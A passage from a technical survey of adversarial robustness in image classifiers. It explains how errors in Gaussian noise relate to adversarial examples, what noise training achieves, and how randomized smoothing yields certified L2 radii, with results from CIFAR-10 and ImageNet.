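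In another experiment, Ford and colleagues built a small perturbation from random errors. They averaged many noisy copies of the second CIFAR-10 picture, all of which the network had misclassified. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original. The average was only 0.33 away, but the network still put it in the wrong class, with a probability of 55.3%. Averaging keeps what the errors share, a small shift towards the boundary.

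Two-dimensional slices through image space showed the same thing. In the slices that Ford and colleagues highlight, the error from random noise and the error from PGD lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. This is hard to reconcile with the early idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny isolated pockets. Some other slices were more complicated, and in one the model assigned the two errors to different classes.

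The adversarially trained network fit the formula worst. Its boundary was farther from the pictures than its errors in noise would predict, which can happen when the boundary is curved. The PGD examples used in training lie close to the pictures, while noisy copies lie many times farther away, so adversarial training can move the nearby boundary away from a picture and still leave errors at the distances that noise reaches.

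Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect, given how often networks fail in noise. This reduces two puzzles to one, but the formula does not explain why networks make errors at σ = 0.1, where people can still recognise most pictures. Like the √d law, it also does not predict what the shortest perturbation looks like.

### What the isoperimetric inequality covers

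The formula requires a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that requires no assumption about the boundary. It resembles the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Among all sets that Gaussian noise falls in with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) has the fewest noisy points near it.

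Let E be the set of images that a network gets wrong, and let μ be the share of noisy copies of a picture that fall in E. For any distance ε,

P(a noisy copy is within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

with equality for a half-space. Now choose ε to be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. The left side is then one half, so Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ can be at most zero, which gives

median distance ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

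The right side is the same expression as before. If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary.

The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error for noisy copies of a picture, but not for the clean picture. Suppose a network were correct everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere beyond. It would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. A typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean picture would be 5.71 from one. Real boundaries look nothing like this, but only experiments such as the comparison of PGD distances with the flat-boundary line can show that.

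The inequality implies that a model with frequent errors in noise cannot be robust around noisy images. A low error rate does not guarantee robustness, though, because the errors can lie in tiny scattered regions that have almost no total volume but still come close to every point. For a given error rate, the typical distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is greatest when the errors fill a half-space.

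Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this best case by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and running 200 steps of PGD from each copy. For all five networks, the median distances to an error were already close to the maximum that the error rates allowed. The true distances may be somewhat shorter, because PGD can miss the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by making errors in noise rarer. Much larger distances would require extremely low error rates. For noisy images at σ = 0.6 to typically be a distance of 5 from an error, the network would have to misclassify fewer than one copy in 10¹⁵.

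### How strong the noise must be

The formula also shows which attacks a given noise level can help against. The table gives the chance that noise moves a CIFAR-10 picture across a flat boundary, for three distances between the picture and the boundary.

| σ | In grey levels | Length of the noise | Boundary at 0.25 | Boundary at 0.5 | Boundary at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 2.8 | 1 in 3.5 million | practically never | practically never |
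| 0.1 | 26 | 5.5 | 0.6% | 1 in 3.5 million | practically never |
| 0.25 | 64 | 14 | 16% | 2.3% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 28 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |

Errors are common only when the distance to the boundary is at most two or three times σ. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through 50,000 pictures, which amounts to ten million noisy copies. If every picture were 0.5 from a flat boundary, noise with σ = 0.1 would cause about three errors in the whole run, and noise with σ = 0.25 would cause about 230,000. Training on noise can therefore protect against L2 attacks whose norm is comparable to σ. The length of the noise vector, σ√d, is 55 times σ on CIFAR-10, but it does not determine the size of attack that the training can resist.

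Noise strong enough to be useful is therefore easy to see. The usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, an average change of 2.3 grey levels. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at that distance, the noise that gives a 1% error rate has a σ of about 0.21, or 55 grey levels. The gap between the perturbation and the noise grows with the size of the picture. In a 224 by 224 photograph, a perturbation of norm 3 averages about two grey levels, but the matching noise has σ = 1.3, more than the full range from black to white.

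Sutton and colleagues proved a bound that seems to contradict a rule without √d in it. For random perturbations drawn from a ball of radius δ around a picture, with a flat boundary at a distance D, the chance of an error is at most

½ (1 − D²/δ²)^(d/2)

This bound falls exponentially with the dimension d if the length δ of the noise stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, random perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack cross the boundary less than once in ten million tries. If the noise per pixel σ stays fixed instead, δ = σ√d grows with d, and the bound approaches ½ exp(−D²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on d. The two results describe the same geometry but differ in whether the length of the noise or the noise per pixel is held constant.

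Sutton and colleagues also construct a case where random noise does cause errors. Each class fills half of a ball, and the flat faces of the two halves touch. In high dimensions, nearly all the points lie within about 1/√d of the boundary, and noise of fixed length moves a point towards it by about the same amount, so the chance of an error stays well above zero in any dimension. As in the table, this chance depends on the ratio of D to the shift that noise causes in one direction.

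This ratio helps reconcile earlier tests of noise training that seemed to disagree. Gu and Rigazio's MNIST network gained only 9% from training with noise of σ = 0.1 when tested against perturbations of norm 2.4, or 24 times σ. Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks gained nothing from noise of σ = 0.06 against attacks on the order of ten times σ. Kindermans and Staats got strong protection from noise of σ = 0.08 against an attack of norm 0.15, less than twice σ.

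### Noise training as a penalty on sensitivity

Counting errors understates what noise does during training, because the loss also rises when noise makes a correct answer less certain. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the effect for weak noise. (Tikhonov regularisation means adding a term to the loss that penalises functions for changing quickly.)

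Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and the loss (y − t)². For a small noise vector ξ, the output at x + ξ is approximately y + g·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ, where g is the gradient of the output and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Bishop squares the difference from the target and averages over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ξ cancel, which leaves, to order σ²,

(y − t)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(y − t) tr(H)

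where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives along each pixel value. At the best solution, y is almost equal to the average target for each input, so the last term drops out when averaged over the data. Training on weak noise therefore has the same solution as training on clean data with the penalty σ²‖g‖², which discourages steep responses to the input. Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. In that case, the penalty on the slope of the class score fades as the network becomes confident.

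The minimal perturbation of a linear model has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, so lowering the slope without lowering the score moves the boundary farther from x. This is why noise training can help against computed perturbations. But the derivation of the penalty assumes that the network is nearly quadratic over the range of the noise. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that linear predictions for ordinary image encoders fail after random changes of less than a third of a grey level, whereas σ = 0.1 is 26 grey levels. For noise strong enough to be useful, the penalty therefore describes the effect of training only roughly.

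In linear regression, where y = w·x, the result is exact at any noise level. The noise adds w·ξ to the output, which has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖², so the average loss is

(w·x − t)² + σ²‖w‖²

An L2 attacker with limit ε can shift the output by anything up to ε‖w‖ in either direction, as Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, writes in setting up the adversarial loss. The worst shift adds to the existing error, which gives

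(|w·x − t| + ε‖w‖)² = (w·x − t)² + 2ε|w·x − t|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

With σ = ε, the last term equals the noise penalty. On an example that the model fits perfectly, noise of length σ√d therefore raises the loss on average by exactly as much as an attack of length σ, so the scaling rule holds here too. The middle term has no counterpart in noise training, because noise reduces an existing error as often as it increases it. For example, if the model is off by 0.5, the weight vector has length 1 and σ = ε = 0.25, the loss rises from 0.25 to an average of 0.31 with noise and to 0.56 with the attack.

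Even with the extra term, adversarial training can lead to the same kind of solution as training on noise. Sabelli studied adversarial training for linear regression on Gaussian inputs. Whenever the training converges, the final weights are those of ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares plus a penalty λ‖w‖². Training a linear model on noise is also ridge regression, with λ = σ², so the right noise strength would give the same weights. With very small training steps, that strength is σ = ε when the model's typical error equals the largest shift the attacker can cause, and it is greater than ε when the typical error is larger. In this case, the attacker's advantage over noise amounts to a stronger penalty. When adversarial training does better than noise of any strength, the reason must be something linear regression lacks, such as a gradient that changes from picture to picture.

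### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 on ImageNet with fresh Gaussian noise added to every picture. They drew a new noise level for each picture, between zero and a maximum of 0.1 or 0.4. For comparison, they used the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had released. They had no such comparison for ImageNet because nobody had yet released an adversarially trained ImageNet network that was robust to PGD.

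Noise training made the networks more robust to small perturbations when tested with 100 steps of PGD. Ford and colleagues call this improvement moderate, and adversarial training produced a larger one. Adversarial training also increased the distance to the nearest error more than noise training did, but noise training did more to raise the noise level a network could tolerate.

One of their measurements allows a rough estimate of the difference. When they trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test pictures had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, all of them are within 0.31 of an error, so at most about 60% of the test set could withstand an attack of that norm. MadryLab's ResNet-50, adversarially trained at a norm of 0.25, had 81% accuracy against attacks of norm 0.25 and 62% at 0.5. The two networks have different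 designs, and the real gap may be wider because the 60% is an upper limit derived from the formula.

Training on noise also did not eliminate errors on noisy images. The table gives the accuracy on noisy images of CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at the same noise level.

| σ | Accuracy on noisy training pictures | Accuracy on noisy test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
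| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The noise was new each time, so the networks could not have memorised it. They had learned to recognise the training pictures through noise, but this ability carried over only partly to new pictures. Strong noise hides some detail, so perfect test accuracy may be impossible, but the 22-point gap at σ = 0.15 is much larger than at weak noise. Ford and colleagues compare this with adversarial training, where robustness on the training pictures also carries over only partly to the test set.

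On ImageNet, training on noise reduced clean accuracy slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2% with noise of up to 0.4 and to 72.4% with noise of up to 0.8. Accuracy on noisy images was 65.2% and 54.0%, respectively.

### Side effects on other distortions

Ford and colleagues also tested the networks on a standard set of everyday distortions, each at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, the results depended heavily on the strength of both the training noise and the distortion.

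| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distortions, average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels), average | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Fog, weakest | 94.9% | 86.8% | 91.5% | 78.9% |
| Fog, strongest | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Reduced contrast, weakest | 94.7% | 86.7% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
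| Reduced contrast, strongest | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

Training on weak noise raised the overall average slightly more than adversarial training did. Stronger noise, which the scaling rule requires for protection against larger attacks, brought the average below that of the ordinary network. The losses were largest on images with reduced contrast. A network trained on noise learns to ignore patterns that are faint compared with σ, and reducing the contrast makes every pattern faint, which may explain these losses. Yin and colleagues later measured similar losses on fog and contrast and traced them to greater sensitivity at low frequencies.

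The ImageNet network showed the same pattern, though less severely. Training on noise of up to 0.4 raised average accuracy over the distortions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.6% on the strongest fog and from 9.7% to 2.8% on the strongest loss of contrast.

Even the gain in Gaussian noise was fragile. The public version of the ImageNet test stores its distorted pictures as JPEG files, and the compression changes the noise so slightly that people can hardly see it. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate when Ford and colleagues added the noise themselves and 10% accurate on the compressed files. Averaged over all five strengths, noise training raised accuracy in Gaussian noise by 27 points without compression and by less than 4 points with it. The network had apparently adapted to the exact statistics of the training noise. An attacker's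 perturbation can have quite different statistics, even when it looks like random noise.

### The MNIST exception and the failed defences

Resistance to attacks does not always bring resistance to noise. Mądry's group adversarially trained a network on MNIST that withstands small L∞ perturbations, but Ford and colleagues found that it did worse than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise.

| Test pictures | Ordinary MNIST network | Adversarially trained MNIST network |
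|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise limited to 100 main directions of the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifts of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white. A network can first round each pixel to 0 or 1, and earlier researchers observed that this network seems to do so. If the threshold is at 0.5, changing every pixel by 0.3 has no effect, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 37 of the 784 pixels (5%) past the threshold. The network's response is therefore far from linear, and the formula does not apply. The isoperimetric inequality still holds because it concerns only the noisy images, which this network often misclassifies.

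Testing with Gaussian noise can also expose defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including rounding pixel values to fewer levels, JPEG compression, removing noise with a second network, and resizing the picture at random. The defences had seemed to work because they left attackers without a useful gradient to follow, so PGD failed to find errors that were still there. Random noise can reveal such errors because it needs no gradient. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas a network trained on noise did much better.

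Measuring errors in Gaussian noise is an easy but partial check of a defence. The MNIST network would fail it despite being robust to small L∞ changes, and a noise-trained network would pass it despite being only moderately robust to attack. A defence that improves L2 distances on colour photographs without reducing errors in noise deserves suspicion, because the two have usually improved together on such images.

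### Comparisons from 2026 and the best results so far

More recent work has mostly confirmed the individual parts of this explanation. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of noisy images, repeating each setting ten times. Making 10% of the training images noisy considerably improved accuracy on noisy test images and had little effect on accuracy on clean ones. They did not test adversarial perturbations, so the result applies only to random noise.

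Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested adversarial attacks on a small Fashion-MNIST network. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.45 (about 115 grey levels) to the input protected the network against weak and moderate attacks about as well as noise they had shaped and added inside the network, but less well against strong attacks. They added the input noise during both training and testing, so the result does not isolate the effect of training on noise.

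Diffusion models learn from noise in a more demanding way, by being trained to remove it. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the internal features of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the noise fixed when extracting the features so that randomness could not hinder the attack. The classifier resisted small L∞ perturbations better than an ordinary network did and was less sensitive to high frequencies, but it was far less robust to larger perturbations than adversarially trained networks. The features were more useful when added to adversarial training, where they improved both clean and robust accuracy.

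Huang and colleagues report that all the competitive models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model only to generate extra training pictures, and reached 84.86% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 limit of 128/255 (about 0.5), 4.44 points above the previous best. Bunzel reports that the current leader has 87.28% robust accuracy and 95.51% clean accuracy. It combines a robust network with the method of *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their averages after training.

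## Training on noise and voting over noisy copies

Training a network on noise makes it moderately resistant to small computed perturbations, but guarantees nothing about its answer on any particular picture. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained a guarantee by also adding noise when classifying a picture. They train a network, the base classifier, on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To classify a new picture, they add fresh noise to many copies of it, run each through the base classifier and return the most common answer. This method is called randomised smoothing, and the base classifier together with the vote is called the smoothed classifier.

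Other researchers had already tried voting over noisy copies as a defence without proving anything about it. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee. They called their method PixelDP and used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much one change in the input can alter the output of a noisy calculation. Li and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee, but both understated how robust the vote is. If σ = 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer, Lecuyer's formula guarantees that perturbations of norm up to 0.28 can't change the result. Cohen and colleagues' formula raises that limit to about 1.16 for the same vote.

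### The certified radius

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy of the picture x. If p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. On CIFAR-10, the noise vectors in this example have a length of about 28, so they are 24 times as long as the longest perturbation the guarantee covers.

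This version of the formula treats all the other classes as one. When the votes against the winner are split among several classes, an upper bound q on the runner-up's share gives a radius of ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large. In practice most of the losing votes go to one class, so Cohen and colleagues use the simpler formula.

This is the formula for the distance to a flat boundary when the error rate is 1 − p. But the smoothed classifier's radius holds for any shape of the base classifier's boundary.

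The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud moved by δ. We know only that the base classifier assigns the winning class, A, to a share p of the first cloud. The worst case is the base classifier that meets this condition and assigns A to as little of the moved cloud as possible.

At a point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

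exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst arrangement therefore gives class A to the points farthest back in that direction, where the ratio is smallest, and continues forwards until A holds a share p of the original cloud. The result is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. (The general form of this argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) After the move, class A keeps a share of

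Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the example, a perturbation of norm 0.5 can lower the winning share from 99% to 91% at worst, one of norm 1 can lower it to 63%, and one of norm 1.16 can lower it to 50%. No larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the base classifier, because for any longer perturbation, a base classifier whose decision region is a half-space could produce the same vote and still have its smoothed version change its answer.

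Individual classifiers can still be much more robust than the formula indicates. Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, even though the certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The original classifier's wrong answers all lie in one interval around that point, so moving the input in either direction makes noisy copies less likely to land there. The formula gives a small radius because it has to assume that moving the input makes wrong answers more likely.

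### Counting votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If the network assigns 99,000 of those 100,000 copies to the guessed class, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.15. When the bound is below one half, the procedure gives no answer.

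The number of copies also limits the radius. If all n copies agree and the permitted failure risk is α, the best available lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and a risk of 0.1%, this bound is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ even if the base classifier gives the same answer on every picture. The limit rises very slowly with more copies.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
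|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. The sampling limit caps the certified radius, so certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero past that cap. With σ = 0.25, for example, no picture can have a certified radius of 1.

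On a single graphics card of the time, certifying one picture took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies of each ImageNet picture and σ = 0.25, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture, was right on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1%, but took 15 seconds per picture. An attacker could also try to make the classifier abstain, since a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote too close to a tie for a small sample of copies to settle.

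### What the training does and what the vote does

Voting over noisy copies doesn't change the predictions of a linear classifier with two classes. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of the copies land on the same side of the flat boundary as the original picture. The certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖. If training on noise makes a linear classifier more robust, the gain comes entirely from the change in its weights.

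A network's answers can vary over much shorter distances. Suppose 1% of noisy copies fall in thin regions of a wrong class, and one of these regions passes right next to the picture. A tiny perturbation then fools the base classifier but hardly changes the vote. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof of the certified radius, showing that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any base classifier. Voting therefore limits how steeply the winning share can fall. The same averaging makes the gradients of smoothed networks more readable.

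But the vote is useful only if the base classifier is usually right on noisy pictures. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for this, because at σ = 0.5, noisy CIFAR-10 pictures lie in a region that contains practically none of its training pictures.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) collects figures that show how badly smoothing fails when the network wasn't trained on noise. The figures are for versions of smoothing that use other kinds of noise and give guarantees in the L1 norm. With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 0.5 was 69.8% for a network trained on noise and 10.2% for one trained on clean pictures. At a radius of 3, the network trained on clean pictures still had 9.1%. A classifier that gave every picture the same class would be perfectly robust and right 10% of the time, so this network was probably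 assigning most pictures to one or two classes in heavy noise.

Training on noise optimizes something close to p. The loss is the average of −log F(x + ε), where F is the probability the network gives to the correct class and ε is the noise. Because the logarithm is concave, this average is never smaller than −log of the average probability. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the average probability, which is a smooth stand-in for p. The training noise should match the noise in the vote. When Cohen and colleagues kept σ at 0.5 for the vote and varied it in training, certified accuracy fell with either weaker or stronger training noise, but it fell more with weaker noise.

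Voting probably makes a noise-trained network more robust, but it is hard to say by how much, because the available results come from different networks and noise levels. The error rates that Ford and colleagues reported suggest that, after noise training with σ = 0.1, at most about 60% of test pictures could withstand a perturbation of norm 0.31. The best smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 61% at norm 0.25, which is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. Voting also gives stronger evidence of robustness. No L2 attack inside the certified radius can succeed, apart from the 0.1% risk of a sampling error, whereas a noise-trained network that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one.

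### Adding computed perturbations to the training

Salman and colleagues combined noise training with adversarial training. They attack the smoothed classifier by looking for the perturbed picture x′ that maximises

−log( average of F(x′ + ε) )

within an L2 limit. In each attack step, they estimate the average from between one and eight noise vectors and follow its gradient. They then train the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed picture, reusing the same noise vectors.

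The order of the logarithm and the average matters. An earlier attack, which Cohen and colleagues found ineffective, maximised the average of −log F(x′ + ε), which means looking for a perturbation that fools the base classifier despite the noise. A few noisy copies on which the network is confidently wrong can make that average large even when most of the votes are still correct. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm comes closer to measuring the vote.

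At a radius of 0.5, the new training raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than the earlier smoothed classifiers' accuracy under actual attacks, so the classifiers themselves had improved, not just the proofs about them. Adversarial training of the base classifier alone gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it trains the network on perturbed pictures without the noise that the vote adds. The guarantee depends on random noise, but including computed perturbations in the training still improves the results.

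Pre-training on ImageNet or adding unlabelled images to the training set also helped, raising certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62% or 63% at a radius of 0.5.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, avoids training the classifier on noise. A separate network trained on noise, the denoiser, cleans up each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it.

The custom denoisers of 2020 worked less well than training on noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with publicly available diffusion models. The method finds the diffusion step where the ratio of noise to picture is the same as at σ, runs the model once at that step to estimate the clean picture, and passes the estimate to the classifier. The table compares certified accuracy at several L2 radii.

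| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 22% | 2% | – | 16% | – | – |
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Noise and adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | 73% | 58% | 38% | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Custom denoiser | 56% | 41% | 19% | 33% | 6% | – |
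| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

In the last row, the CIFAR-10 classifier had some further training on denoised pictures, while the ImageNet classifier had none. The ImageNet classifier had 305 million parameters, many more than the ResNet-50 in the two rows with noise training. It reached 88.6% accuracy on clean pictures by itself, so part of the gain on ImageNet comes from a better classifier. Extra data and a larger classifier mattered less on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, with the same further training, still had a certified accuracy of 63.8% at 0.5.

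The advantage disappears at large radii, which need strong noise. Carlini and colleagues think a diffusion model then adds false details, sometimes from another class, which mislead the classifier. Running the full diffusion process, which adds fresh noise at each of its many steps, made the pictures sharper but less faithful to the original. A later sampling method that adds no fresh noise did better than the single step. At σ = 1, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each copy.

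Carlini and colleagues also trained diffusion models on restricted sets of noise levels. With a denoiser trained only at σ = 0.25, an ordinary classifier labelled 79.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at that level, but only 16.2% at σ = 0.5. With a standard diffusion model, trained on a wide range of levels, accuracy was higher even at σ = 0.25, at 85.5%, and was 72.3% at σ = 0.5. Networks trained on noise thus adapt closely to the noise in their training data, as Ford and colleagues also found when JPEG compression undid most of the benefit of such training.

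### Choosing the noise level

Every entry in the table uses the noise level that works best for that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. For the ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained, more noise made it possible to certify larger radii but lowered accuracy on clean pictures and at small radii. With σ = 0.25, accuracy on clean pictures was 67%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 but zero at 1. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy at 0.5 fell to 38%, but 12% of pictures had a certified radius of at least 3.

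Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each picture. One smoothed network picks the level and another classifies the picture with it. They give a computer-checked proof that the usual radius remains valid as long as the chosen level stays the same for every picture within that radius. The level is also chosen by a vote, so that choice has its own certified radius, and the guarantee extends only as far as the smaller of the two radii.

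On ImageNet, this method had a certified accuracy of 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at a radius of 1, compared with 55.8% and 41.0% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise. But a classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at both radii, with 64.4% and 52.4%, and its clean accuracy was also slightly higher. The adaptive method did better at the larger radius of 2, where its certified accuracy was 17.0% and the fixed classifier's was zero. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 noisy copies took the adaptive method about 23 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for ordinary smoothing on the same machine.

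### Guarantees in other norms

The perturbations that Gaussian smoothing covers form exactly an L2 ball. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value across its full range, or a thousand values by about 8 grey levels each. An L∞ attacker who can change each of the d pixel values by up to s can produce a perturbation of L2 length s√d, so a certified radius R guarantees protection only up to s = R/√d.

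In the example with σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, the radius of 1.16 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is a change of 0.021 per pixel value, or about 5 grey levels. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it is 0.003, or less than one grey level.

Converting an L2 guarantee into an L∞ guarantee works well enough for very small changes. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an L∞ limit of 2/255, which corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.435. This was then the best certified result at that limit, ahead of methods designed for the L∞ norm. The usual limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Their certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 was 24%, while the current leader on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. On ImageNet pictures, a limit of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, about twice the largest in the table.

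A better analysis of the Gaussian vote cannot avoid this loss. If s is larger than R/√d, changing every pixel value by s produces a perturbation longer than R, and Cohen and colleagues proved that some base classifier with the same vote changes its smoothed answer at the perturbed image.

Other kinds of noise face a similar barrier. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that any noise that guarantees an L∞ radius of s for every base classifier must have a typical size of order s√d in nearly all pixel values. In the same year, Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved that if the noise is drawn independently for each pixel value and its level is fixed, the largest L∞ radius it can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. When s is 8/255, s√d is 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on a 224 by 224 picture, on a scale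 where black is 0 and white is 1. These theorems limit what anyone can prove from the votes alone. L∞ robustness may still be possible, and a method that uses more information about the network could prove it.

Larger pictures tolerate somewhat stronger noise, because an object covers more pixels. Cohen and colleagues give an exact version of this argument. A smoothed classifier for small pictures can be used on pictures with twice the width and height if each block of four pixels is averaged first. The averaging halves the noise, so σ can double, and the certified radius doubles too. But √d also doubles, so the guaranteed change per pixel value stays the same. The larger L2 radius also comes with a loss of fine detail, since the classifier receives only the small picture.

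For the L1 norm, the choice of noise matters. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on uniform noise had a certified accuracy of 29.2% at an L1 radius of 3, compared with about 7% for those trained on Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Smoothing is no longer the only method with guarantees on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose output can't move by more than the length of any change to the picture. A short perturbation therefore can't overturn a large enough lead in the winning class's score. As with a linear classifier, the certified radius is that lead divided by the steepest possible slope. The method uses no noise or voting, so the guarantee can't fail because of sampling error.

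Their largest CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra pictures from a diffusion model, classified 92.7% of clean pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy was 68.6% at an L2 radius of 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. The diffusion denoiser certified 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. Its certified accuracy at 0.28 and 0.42 must lie between those two figures, so it does better at 0.42 and probably at 0.28 too. The gap is wider on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, a network with two billion parameters certified 22.4%, compared with 54.3% for the diffusion denoiser.

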